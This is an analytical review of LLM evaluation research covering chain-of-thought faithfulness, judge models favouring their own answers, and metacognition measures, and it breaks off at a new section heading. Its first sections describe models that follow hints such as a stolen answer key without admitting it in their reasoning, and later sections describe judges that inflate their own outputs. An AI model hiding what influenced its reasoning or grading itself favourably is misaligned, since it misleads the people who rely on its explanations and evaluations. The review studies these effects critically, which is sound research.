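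The models in Young's study did differ considerably in how often they switched. On average over the six hints, MiniMax-M2.5 switched to the hinted answer 20% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 45% of the time. The mix of hints also matters. When the hint was the model's supposed earlier answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 35.5% of the counted cases, compared with 79.4% for the stolen answer key. There were 650 cases of the first kind and 3,232 of the second, so the overall rate of 69.7% mostly reflects the hints that caused many switches. If the five kinds of hint in this calculation had equal weight, the rate would be 63.3%. (The sixth kind only moves the hinted answer to position A, so it adds no text for the reasoning to mention.)

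Some switches may have nothing to do with the hint. An unsure model may change its answer after any small change to the prompt, and if it picks another option at random, it will land on the hinted one a third of the time. The study would then count the model's reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 20 questions, four of them by chance. Even if it mentions the hint on the other 16, it scores only 80%. This probably affects weaker models more, since they are unsure more often.

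### Size explains little of the difference

Young found almost no relation between faithfulness and the number of parameters a model uses for each token (R² = 0.07), but this is only weak evidence that size doesn't matter. The result comes from eleven models and excludes the lowest-scoring one, Seed-1.6-Flash, because its developer has not disclosed its size. The correlation is about 0.27, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.39 to 0.75. The models also come from nine families with different training.

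Accuracy appears to matter more. Young also reports each model's accuracy without hints. Calculated from those figures, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness is 0.69 across the 12 models (interval about 0.19 to 0.91). More capable models may be more likely to disclose a hint's influence. They may also switch answers by accident less often, or switch on different questions, and the overall rates can't separate these explanations.

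The scores also depend on how the researcher detects an admission. Young's main method asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an admission. A panel of three models then judged only the remaining cases. For the professor hint, the first method gave a faithfulness rate of 54% and the second 97%. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh with one method and first with the other, although Young says that the models' relative rankings are stable across the two.

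Results from different studies are even harder to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues and 75% in Young's, which used more explicit hints, a different classifier and possibly an updated version of the model. Results also depend on which text the researcher reads. A simple keyword search found mentions of the hint in 93% of the reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and in none of its final answers.

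Models of equal size can differ a lot in measured faithfulness. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but Young's main method scores them at 56% and 81%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that reasoning steps were necessary 37% of the time for a MiniMax model and 0% for Qwen3.5-122B, although both use 10 billion parameters per token. The paper attributes such differences mainly to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Training is a plausible cause, but models from different developers differ in many other ways.

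### Tasks that require written steps

If larger models depend less on their written reasoning only because they can solve problems without it, the trend should disappear on problems they can't solve that way. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested this on 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each problem starts with four letters in four numbered boxes and lists between 2 and 24 swaps. The model writes down the contents of the boxes after each swap. Without written steps, even the largest models did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps.

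Xin then replaced one of the written states with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the model relies on what it has written, its final answer should follow from the wrong state. This happened 16% to 18% of the time with the smallest Qwen3 models and 97% to 100% with the largest. Lanham and colleagues had found the opposite trend. Post-training made little difference. From 4 billion parameters up, the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 differed by no more than 3 points on problems where they had made no mistake before the edit.

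Capability is a confounder here too. A model that can't keep track of the boxes can't follow the edit either, and following the edit correlated at 0.99 with getting the earlier steps right. Xin therefore looked separately at problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. Among the 12 more capable models, larger ones still followed the edit more often, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Xin concludes that small models' answers depend less on their steps even when those steps are right.

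That conclusion is doubtful, because the model also has to get every step after the edit right. A model that relies completely on its written steps but makes a mistake on 3% of them will complete ten more steps correctly only 74% of the time. No model ignored the edit and returned to the correct states in more than 6% of cases. When the more capable models failed to follow the edit, they mostly ended up with a different wrong answer, which looks more like errors in tracking the states than independence from the written steps.

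The restriction to correct steps also changes the mix of problems, because it keeps nearly all of them for the largest models but only about 22% for the smallest, probably those with few swaps before the edit. The experiment shows that models of up to 14 billion parameters can depend almost entirely on their written steps when the task requires it. It is much less clear that larger models depend on their written steps more than small models do.

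Difficulty has a similar effect in much larger models. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its hidden states while it was still reasoning. They compared these predictions with those of another model that read only the reasoning text. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the classifiers could predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B long before the model reading the text could. On harder science questions from GPQA Diamond, the gap was much smaller, especially for DeepSeek-R1, where the two kinds of prediction improved at nearly the same rate.

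Boppana and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with four smaller models trained to imitate it. On MMLU, they could generally predict larger models' answers earlier, though results for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were similar. They left GPQA Diamond out of this comparison because the smaller models found it so hard that they kept choosing the same few options, which would have made their answers easy to predict for the wrong reason. The exclusion was sensible, but it limits the comparison by size to MMLU, the test on which large models least need to reason.

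The evidence supports only the claim that a larger model's answer depends less on the reasoning it writes when the model can answer the question immediately. It doesn't follow that the reasoning is false, or that the model's answer to a harder problem wouldn't depend on it.

Researchers disagree about what counts as faithful when the reasoning contains a mistake. Xin cites a study by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) in which larger models lost much less accuracy than smaller ones after the researchers put errors into the models' mathematical reasoning. Ignoring a mistake suggests, by Lanham and colleagues' standard, that the model wasn't relying on its reasoning. But a model may also notice the mistake and correct it in later steps, and then the text describes what happened quite well. Counting unchanged answers can't distinguish these two cases.

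Human judgements of faithfulness avoid this problem but are also linked to accuracy. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 pieces of reasoning by four models. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had fewer unfaithful cases than two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. But the experts labelled the reasoning unfaithful in 23% of cases with a right answer and 52% of cases with a wrong one. If those rates were the same for every model, the experts would label 26% of the reasoning unfaithful for a model with 90% accuracy and 35% for a model with 60% accuracy.

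Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B on algebra problems (89% against 75%) but had slightly more unfaithful reasoning (26% against 22%), so accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences in faithfulness. The experts could not see how a model had reached its answer, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps. But a capable model may skip a step because the step is easy for it.

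## Do models favour their own answers when they judge?

Several of the studies above used one language model, called a judge, to label or grade the text of others, because people are slow and expensive. A judge that is also one of the models under comparison may give its own answers an unfair advantage. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that judges do favour their own answers, and suggested that this happens because they recognise their own writing.

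Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 summarise news articles from two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then chose between one of its own summaries and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote them. GPT-4 gave its own summaries an average probability of 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-3.5 gave its own 0.58 and 0.43, and Llama 2 gave its own about 0.51 on both. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries. On XSUM, its recognition score rose from 0.54 to 0.90 and its preference for its own summaries from 0.58 to 0.90.

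GPT-4's summaries may have been better. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for quality, but they offer some indirect evidence that quality was not the only factor. If two models' ratings reflect the same difference in quality between their summaries, their preferences for their own summaries should add up to 1. In the experiment, they added up to more than 1.

That argument fails if one of the judges is guessing. Suppose GPT-4's summaries are better and GPT-4 picks them 80% of the time, while Llama 2 can't tell the difference and picks its own 50% of the time. The two rates add up to 1.3, although neither model favours itself. The weaker judges did seem to guess a lot. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed 16% of its preferences, GPT-3.5 55% and Llama 2 88%, averaged over the two datasets.

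Training GPT-3.5 to recognise its own output also made it guess less. On XSUM, the share of its preferences that reversed when the two summaries were swapped fell from 58% to 9%. Among the preferences that didn't reverse, the share for its own summaries still rose from 72% to 94%, so less guessing explains only part of the increase in self-preference.

### Replacing the judge's own answer

An outside standard, such as an answer key, can show whether the answer a judge prefers is actually better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates cases in which a judge rightly prefers its own better answer from cases in which it prefers its own worse one. Much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate, but when their own answers were wrong, stronger models favoured them more than weaker models did.

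This still doesn't deal with guessing, because a judge that guesses at random will vote for about half of its own wrong answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore added a control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They kept only the cases where the judge's answer had lost to a reference model's answer by the outside standard. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer that had also lost to that reference answer, and had the judge vote again. In this second vote, the judge has no answer of its own to favour.

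corrected self-preference = average of [s(own answer, reference answer) − s(substitute answer, reference answer)]

Here s is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers, averaged over both orders. If a judge votes for its own losing answers 40% of the time and for other models' losing answers 35% of the time, its corrected self-preference is 5 points. When several substitutes were available, the researchers averaged over them.

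Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to 16 judges and nine datasets, taken from four earlier studies:

| Earlier study | Datasets | Outside standard |
|---|---|---|
| *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* | MATH500 (mathematics), MBPP+ (code), MMLU (knowledge) | Answer keys and program tests |
| *Beyond the Surface* (2025) | AlpacaEval (instructions), TruthfulQA, German–English translation | Majority vote of three other models |
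| Panickssery and colleagues | XSUM, CNN/DailyMail | GPT-5 |
| *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) | QuALITY (reading comprehension) | Answer key |

### The trend with size reverses

On AlpacaEval, six Qwen2.5 models judged their own losing answers against better answers from Llama 3.1 70B. The third column follows from the other two by subtraction.

| Size of judge | Votes for its own losing answers | Votes for other models' losing answers | Corrected self-preference |
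|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

(For the 7-billion model, Roytburg and colleagues also give 37.6% and 4.9 points, pooled over five opponents.)

The second column makes the smallest model look the most biased and the largest the least, because larger models are better at recognising losing answers and so vote less often for their own. The smallest model votes for losing answers half the time whoever wrote them, which is what guessing would produce. The 32-billion model votes for losing answers only 10% of the time when other models wrote them, but 22% of the time when it wrote them itself. The corrected figure therefore rises with size, even though the raw figure falls.

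Most of this rise could occur even if models of every size had the same tendency to favour their own answers. A judge that ignores the content of the answers can't show favouritism, so the figure of −0.2 is partly a floor effect. Suppose each judge guesses in some cases and reads the answers in the rest. When it reads them, it votes for its own losing answer 15% of the time and never for another model's losing answer. We can infer the share of guesses from the third column, because half of all guesses go to the losing answer. The predicted corrected figures, from the smallest model to the largest, are then 0, 0.3, 1.9, 5.3, 10.3 and 11.9. These are close to the real figures, except that the 3-billion model slightly disfavours its own answers.

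The models also lost on different questions, and the comparison includes 1,476 cases for the smallest model and 873 for the largest. A small model probably loses many of its cases by a wide margin and a large one more narrowly, and favouritism can more easily affect a close contest. A fairer comparison would use only the questions on which every model lost.

On the datasets with definite answers, the corrected figures also tend to rise with size, but the raw ones do not always fall. Each cell below gives the raw percentage, then the corrected figure in points.

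| Size of judge | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 48.1 / −1.5 | 50.1 / −0.4 | 53.9 / 2.8 |
| 7 billion | 49.7 / 9.4 | 45.0 / 6.6 | 52.8 / 10.3 |
| 14 billion | 35.7 / −2.8 | 25.8 / 6.9 | 60.0 / 12.9 |
| 32 billion | 49.1 / 12.4 | 15.3 / 0.5 | 67.6 / 17.1 |
| 72 billion | 54.1 / 20.0 | 25.8 / 10.3 | 62.0 / 19.3 |

The code results show roughly the same reversal as those for AlpacaEval. On MMLU, both figures rise. The questions a judge lost there are ones it answered wrongly, and a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one will tend to vote for it whichever model wrote it. Even the 72-billion-parameter model voted for other models' wrong answers 43% of the time. The mathematics results are weak evidence because the larger models lost so rarely that each has only 20 to 30 cases.

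Self-preference depends on more than model size. On MMLU, corrected self-preference was 7.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 23.3 points for the same-sized version of Llama 3.3.

### What the 89.6% means

Roytburg and colleagues describe the effect of their control in two ways, both using the figure 89.6%. In the introduction, they attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. The wording in the abstract could also mean that the results that remain statistically significant account for 89.6% of self-preference.

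The tables support the first reading. They list the percentage by which the control reduces self-preference for each of 54 combinations of judge and dataset. The unweighted average of these percentages is 89.6%, excluding the four combinations that involve news summaries. It includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when the corrected self-preference is below zero. Capping these reductions at 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

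The judges also varied widely around the average. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AlpacaEval, the control removed only 47% of the raw figure. Self-preference remained statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations. Some values in the paper's text differ from those in its tables. For Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval, the text gives 49% before the correction and 3.2 points after it, while the table gives 39.1% and 6.8 points.

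### Two losing answers may not be equally bad

The control assumes that the substitute is about as bad as the answer it replaces. It looks doubtful for the news summaries, where the corrected figures are strongly negative. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 voted for its own losing summaries 49% of the time and for the substitutes 67% of the time. GPT-4 may underrate its own summaries, but the substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have lost by smaller margins. There were also only 59 cases.

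Roytburg and colleagues defend their substitutes by showing that a judge's win rate correlates at 0.85 with the win rate of the models that wrote the substitutes. This supports the substitutes on average, but not for any particular pair of answers. They also repeated the analysis of mathematics, code and knowledge using only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. Corrected self-preference fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for the 72-billion Qwen model and from 11.6 to 3.9 for the 32-billion one, with standard errors of about 4 points for the stricter figures. They consider the results consistent, but the size of the effect is much less certain in the stricter analysis.

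The outside standard can also be wrong, especially where other models supply it. On AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA and translation, pairs of the three models agreed at 0.60 to 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If these models mark a good answer as a loss, a judge that rightly votes for its own answer will appear biased. The subtraction cancels such errors only if they affect the substitutes equally often. If a strong judge gives better answers than its substitutes, it may have more good answers marked as losses, which would inflate the corrected figures for the largest models.

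### Estimating the bias by regression

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used every answer, including those that won, and took human ratings as the outside standard. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers, and then scored all of them on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. Three people also rated each answer. The regression is, in simplified form:

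judge's score = judge's leniency + slope × human score + bonus for own answers + bonus for the same family

The slope shows how closely a judge follows the human ratings. If people rated two answers at 0.5, a judge with a slope of 0.8, a bonus of 0.25 and no leniency would give 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to another model's. Guessing doesn't create a bonus here, because a judge that scores at random gives its own answers the same average score as other models' answers.

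GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from the same developer. The bonuses were small, at around 0.02, and most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size as the bonuses.

The results could still partly reflect capability, because the human ratings are noisy. Agreement between raters averaged 0.28 on a scale that corrects for chance, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. Noise in the human scores flattens the estimated slope. Suppose a model's answers really are 0.10 better than the others and its scores as a judge are fair. If noise halves the slope, the regression accounts for only 0.05 of the difference, and the other 0.05 looks like self-preference. Strong models would then appear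 to favour their own answers, and weak models to underrate theirs.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of noise can inflate the estimates. They found similar results when they replaced the human ratings with ratings by other models, but those ratings are noisy too. Noise can't easily explain the result for Llama 3 8B, though, which was harshest on faithfulness to the source text, where people saw hardly any difference between the models.

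### Later tests disagree

A regression can also include a term for how good each model's answers are in general. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for an experiment that involved no writing. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200, then scored all the sets from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than other models' sets, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly.

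Judges still favoured their own sets by 0.18 points after adjustment for each judge's severity and each model's skill at choosing. This effect came from Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly the same scores to everything. Without them, the effect was 0.003 points. A judge that scores everything alike can create a false effect if other judges rate its sets poorly. The regression then predicts that it will give its own sets lower scores, and when it gives them its usual score, the difference counts as self-preference.

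Labels did affect the scores. The same set scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed the set to another language model, regardless of the set's actual source. Panickssery and colleagues had found a similar effect with GPT-4. When they swapped the author labels, its preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 to 0.32 on XSUM, but only from 0.94 to 0.89 on CNN/DailyMail.

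Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found clear self-preference without labels. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did on average, and the mean gap was 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26).

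The answer's quality can't explain the difference, because the answer stays the same, and random guessing can't explain all of it. A judge that ranks at random puts its own answer at 4.5 on average, so it would seem to favour itself by 2.5 places if the other judges ranked that answer seventh, and to be 2.5 places too harsh if they ranked it second. Guessing alone would therefore make models with good answers look harsh on themselves, and none of the eight models did.

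The models may instead be applying the same taste when they write and when they judge. A model that values long, detailed answers will tend to write them and to rank them highly. This would fit Chae and colleagues' finding that self-preference disappeared when there was no writing to judge. It would also fit Ansari and colleagues' finding that revealing which model wrote each answer weakened self-preference slightly, by 0.09 places. Roytburg and colleagues' control would not remove this effect, because the substitute comes from a model with different habits. Under either explanation, the judge's own answers would gain an advantage in a ranking of models.

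## Comparing how well models know when they are right

Models can also rate their confidence in each of their answers. If confidence is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a user can save time by checking only the low-confidence answers. Psychologists call the monitoring of one's own thinking metacognition, and researchers have started using psychologists' methods for studying it to compare language models. These comparisons are difficult because how well a model's confidence appears to separate right answers from wrong ones depends partly on how many questions it gets right, and which ones.

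### Why good calibration isn't enough

Researchers usually assess a model's confidence by measuring its calibration. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and likewise at other levels. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group.

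Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, compares two imaginary models. Model A gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and gives 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The calibration error is zero for A and 0.16 for B. But B's confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, whereas A's is the same for every answer and so can't help anyone decide which to check.

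Calibration error depends both on how much a model knows and on how well its confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on every answer. If it gets 90% right on one test and 60% on a harder one, its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.30, although on both tests its confidence gives no information about which answers are right.

The Brier score averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain how to split it into three parts:

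Brier score = outcome variance + calibration − resolution

The outcome variance is a(1 − a), where a is accuracy, so it depends only on how often the model is right. Calibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. For Cacioli's two models, the parts are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome variance | 0.09 | 0.16 |
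| Calibration | 0 | 0.074 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.074 |

B has the better Brier score and the worse calibration error. But the Brier score still depends on how much a model knows. If a perfectly calibrated model gave every answer the same confidence, raising its accuracy from 60% to 90% would improve its Brier score from 0.24 to 0.09, though it would be no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

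### Sensitivity and efficiency

Fleming and Lau use the term metacognitive sensitivity for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the type 2 ROC curve (AUROC2), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Model A scores 0.5, which is chance level, and model B scores 1.

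Sensitivity also depends on performance. Someone who guesses in a two-choice task is right half the time and can't tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. Signal detection theory, which treats a decision as a judgement based on noisy evidence, can be used to calculate the best sensitivity a person could reach at a given level of performance. It measures performance by d′, the distance between the two alternatives in units of the noise. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC2 of about 0.66. With a d′ of 2, the figures are 84% and about 0.80. Both observers use their evidence perfectly, but judged by AUROC2, the more accurate one seems to have better self-monitoring.

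Metacognitive efficiency is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, relative to their task performance. To estimate it, psychologists calculate the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings, called meta-d′, and divide it by the person's actual d′. Someone with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4 has an efficiency of 0.7, which Fleming and Lau interpret as losing 30% of the evidence between the decision and the confidence rating.

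### One comparison, two measures

Cacioli applied these ideas to four open models: Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions, at seven temperature settings. The four models gave 224,000 answers in total. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer. Asking the models for a percentage would have been less precise. Cacioli cites a study by Dai in which more than 78% of such percentages were one of three round numbers.

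The original version of the paper compared the models by meta-d′/d′. This was a mistake because the ratio requires a choice between two alternatives, and a question such as "Who wrote *Emma*?" doesn't offer one. Cacioli had used "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives and confidence as the evidence for them. Both d′ and meta-d′ then came from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio had to be close to 1. The small remaining differences reflected how widely confidence varied among wrong answers compared with right ones, which correlated with the ratio at 0.95.

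In a version dated 15 July 2026, Cacioli replaced the ratio with a measure from information theory:

information score = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the entropy of correctness, which measures how uncertain we are about whether an answer is right before we see the model's confidence. I is the mutual information, which measures how much seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. Suppose a model is right half the time and has high confidence in 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Seeing the confidence reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72, so the score is 0.28. A model that always gives the same confidence scores 0.

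The new measure reversed the comparison between the models. Mistral had the lowest value on the property that the old ratio followed, but it came first on the new measure. These were the results on TriviaQA at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Accuracy | Information score | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.7% | 0.328 | 0.855 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 42.8% | 0.292 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 54.3% | 0.276 | 0.831 |
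| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% | 0.143 | 0.747 |

The more accurate a model was, the less useful its confidence was for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The rank correlation between the two was −1.00. Cacioli reported the same pattern on Natural Questions.

The pattern could easily arise without any difference in self-monitoring, as Cacioli acknowledged. Weak models make many obvious mistakes with low confidence, while strong models' mistakes are more often near misses. Suppose a test has 40 easy questions, 40 obscure ones and 20 with a tempting wrong answer. A weak model gets the easy questions right, guesses wrongly and with low confidence on the obscure ones, and confidently falls for the tempting answers. A strong model also knows the obscure answers but is otherwise identical, including in its confidence on the tempting questions. The weak model has an AUROC2 of 0.83 and the strong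 one 0.5, because the strong model makes no mistakes with low confidence.

Dividing by H doesn't correct for this, because H depends only on how many answers are wrong, not on how hard the mistakes are to spot. The division made almost no difference in this study because the four values of H were within 2.4% of one another. The information score ranked the models in the same order as AUROC2. The new measure was suitable for open-ended questions, but here it was in effect a measure of sensitivity.

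Cacioli also calculated how much accuracy would rise if a user kept only the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence. The gain was 28.0 percentage points for Mistral and 17.4 for Gemma. Gemma had slightly less room to improve, but this explains little of the gap, because Mistral achieved about 66% of its largest possible gain and Gemma about 44%. Cacioli argued that differences in accuracy affect these gains less because each model is compared with itself. That is only partly true, since a model whose mistakes are easy to spot will also gain more from discarding doubtful answers.

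### Wrong marks for right answers

All these results depended on an automatic scorer. It accepted an answer that exactly matched a listed answer or scored at least 0.85 on a spelling similarity test. This test divides twice the number of matching characters by the total length of the two texts. If the listed answer is "Paris", then "The capital of France is Paris." scores only 0.28, so the scorer marks it wrong.

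A scorer can make more errors on a model that writes longer answers, and so show a difference in accuracy where none exists. Suppose two models both answer 80% of questions correctly, but the scorer wrongly rejects half of the wordier model's correct answers and a quarter of the other's. Measured accuracy would be 40% for the wordier model and 60% for the other.

The effect on measured self-monitoring is harder to predict. If the scorer rejects right answers that a model gave with high confidence, the model will seem overconfident, and its confidence will seem less informative than it is. But if a model's long answers tend to have lower average probabilities than its short ones, its confidence will partly predict length, and therefore the scorer's verdict. The model would then get credit for self-monitoring even though its confidence only separated long answers from short ones.

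The agreement between TriviaQA and Natural Questions can't rule out such errors, because both tests used the same models and the same scorer.

Four models are also too few for any of these correlations to mean much, even with 224,000 answers. If four models are ranked at random, a correlation of at least 0.80 in either direction arises one time in three, and a perfect one in either direction arises one time in twelve. Swapping two neighbouring models turns −1.00 into −0.80, and in the table above, Mistral and the base version of Llama differ in accuracy by only 0.1 points, or about five questions out of 5,000.

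The argument against using meta-d′ on open-ended questions is stronger because it doesn't depend on how anyone scores the answers or on the number of models.

Comparisons within one model should be less vulnerable to this kind of scoring error, as long as the model's answers stay about the same length. For all four models, confidence was most informative on arts and literature. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered every model's accuracy but hardly changed the information score, except for the base version of Llama. Both findings held under both measures, although the exact figures depend on the scorer.

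### Making everyone equally accurate

Psychologists have long had to deal with differences in performance. One solution Fleming and Lau mention is to adjust task difficulty for each person until everyone is about equally accurate, and then compare their sensitivity.

In *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, Rahnev and Fleming (2019) examined the staircase, a common way of holding accuracy steady. The task gets harder after two right answers in a row and easier after a wrong one. It settles at the difficulty where the chance of two right answers in a row is 50%. If p is the chance of one right answer, then p² = 0.5, so p is about 71%.

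A staircase equalises accuracy, but it also mixes easy and hard trials. Rahnev and Fleming give an extreme example in which half the trials are impossible and half are trivial. A person would be right on 50% of the impossible trials and all of the trivial ones, or 75% overall. She would have low confidence on every impossible trial and high confidence on every trivial one. Her AUROC2 would be 0.83, although she can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. If every trial were equally hard and she were right 75% of the time, even ideal self-monitoring would give her an AUROC2 of only about 0.71.

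Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people said which of two displays contained a patch with higher contrast, while a staircase adjusted the contrast throughout. They calculated each person's self-monitoring from all 500 trials, and again from only the trials at the contrast that person saw most often, about 122 on average. Task performance was similar in both sets of trials, but using all the trials raised AUROC2 by 0.034 and meta-d′/d′ by 0.178, and also raised the three other measures they tried. The increase was not due to the larger number of trials, and it was greater for people whose staircases had varied more.

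The inflation may also hide differences between people. Those with poorer self-monitoring at a single contrast tended to have more variable staircases, which inflated the estimates more. Rahnev and Fleming therefore recommend using one level of difficulty, or analysing each level separately and averaging the results.

This advice is hard to follow with language models because questions have no setting, like contrast, that adjusts their difficulty. Even without a staircase, a benchmark mixes trivial and impossible questions, and the mixture differs from model to model. The weak model's AUROC2 of 0.83 in the invented test above came from such a mixture. Choosing separate questions for each model would equalise accuracy, but the models would then have taken different tests, and comparing them would require something like an item response model to put the questions on a common scale. Each model's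 questions would also have to be about equally difficult for that model, or the problem that Rahnev and Fleming found would return.

### Does the ratio remove the effect of performance?

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes meta-d′/d′ as a way to adjust metacognitive sensitivity for task performance. Recent work only partly supports the stronger claim that the ratio is independent of performance. If it were, there would be no need to equalise accuracy in two-choice tasks.

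*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) describes two earlier studies with conflicting results. Shekhar and Rahnev found that AUROC2 and meta-d′ depended strongly on performance but the ratio meta-d′/d′ did not. Guggenmos found that the ratio, like the other measures he tested, correlated with d′ across people. This correlation could mean that the ratio fails to remove the effect of performance, or that people who are better at a task really monitor themselves differently. Rahnev then tested 17 measures, including the ratio, on large sets of human data. Many depended strongly on task performance, and none had all the properties a researcher would want.

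Dividing meta-d′ by d′ also gives an unreliable ratio when d′ is small. Suppose d′ and meta-d′ are both 2, so the true ratio is 1. Misestimating d′ by 0.2 changes the ratio to 0.91 or 1.11, depending on the direction of the error. If both are 0.5, the same error changes it to 0.71 or 1.67. Chance errors in d′ can create a false relation between the ratio and performance, because overestimating d′ makes a model look both more accurate and less efficient.

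The earlier paper *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how unstable the ratio can be. Cacioli tested the post-trained Llama 3 8B twice on the same 3,000 questions, once with its parameters stored at 16-bit precision and once in a compressed format. Of the four subjects, arts and literature had the highest ratio at 16 bits (1.54) and the lowest in the compressed format (0.61). The correlation between the two formats' rankings of the subjects by ratio was 0.00. The rankings by AUROC2 were identical, though this may be partly luck, since three of the four subjects had AUROC2 values within 0.012 of one another at 16 bits.

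Most of the change in ranking came from dividing meta-d′ by d′. The subjects' ranking by meta-d′ alone was similar in both formats, with a correlation of 0.80, but d′ rose for some subjects and fell for others. All eight values of d′ were below 0.9. These questions were also open-ended, so the ratio had the same flaw that later led Cacioli to abandon it.

The ratio is easier to defend when the task really has two alternatives and d′ is about the same for every model. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium three two-alternative tasks, with at least 10,000 trials each. In one task, the models judged whether a text was positive or negative. Their d′ values did not differ detectably, but DeepSeek's ratio was 0.16 lower than GPT-5's and 0.20 lower than Mistral's. A difference in overall performance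 is therefore unlikely to explain the differences in the ratio.

In another task, the models had to detect whether "the" had been deleted from a sentence. GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model. Its ratio was also higher, but Servajean and Servajean could not establish that the difference was large enough to matter. Here the conclusion depends much more on whether dividing by d′ removes the effect of performance. Rahnev and Fleming's objection applies even to the result on positive and negative texts, because different texts may be hard for two models with the same d′, and the model whose texts divide more sharply into easy and hard will seem to know better when it is right.

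## Scores that depend on the harness and the scoring rule

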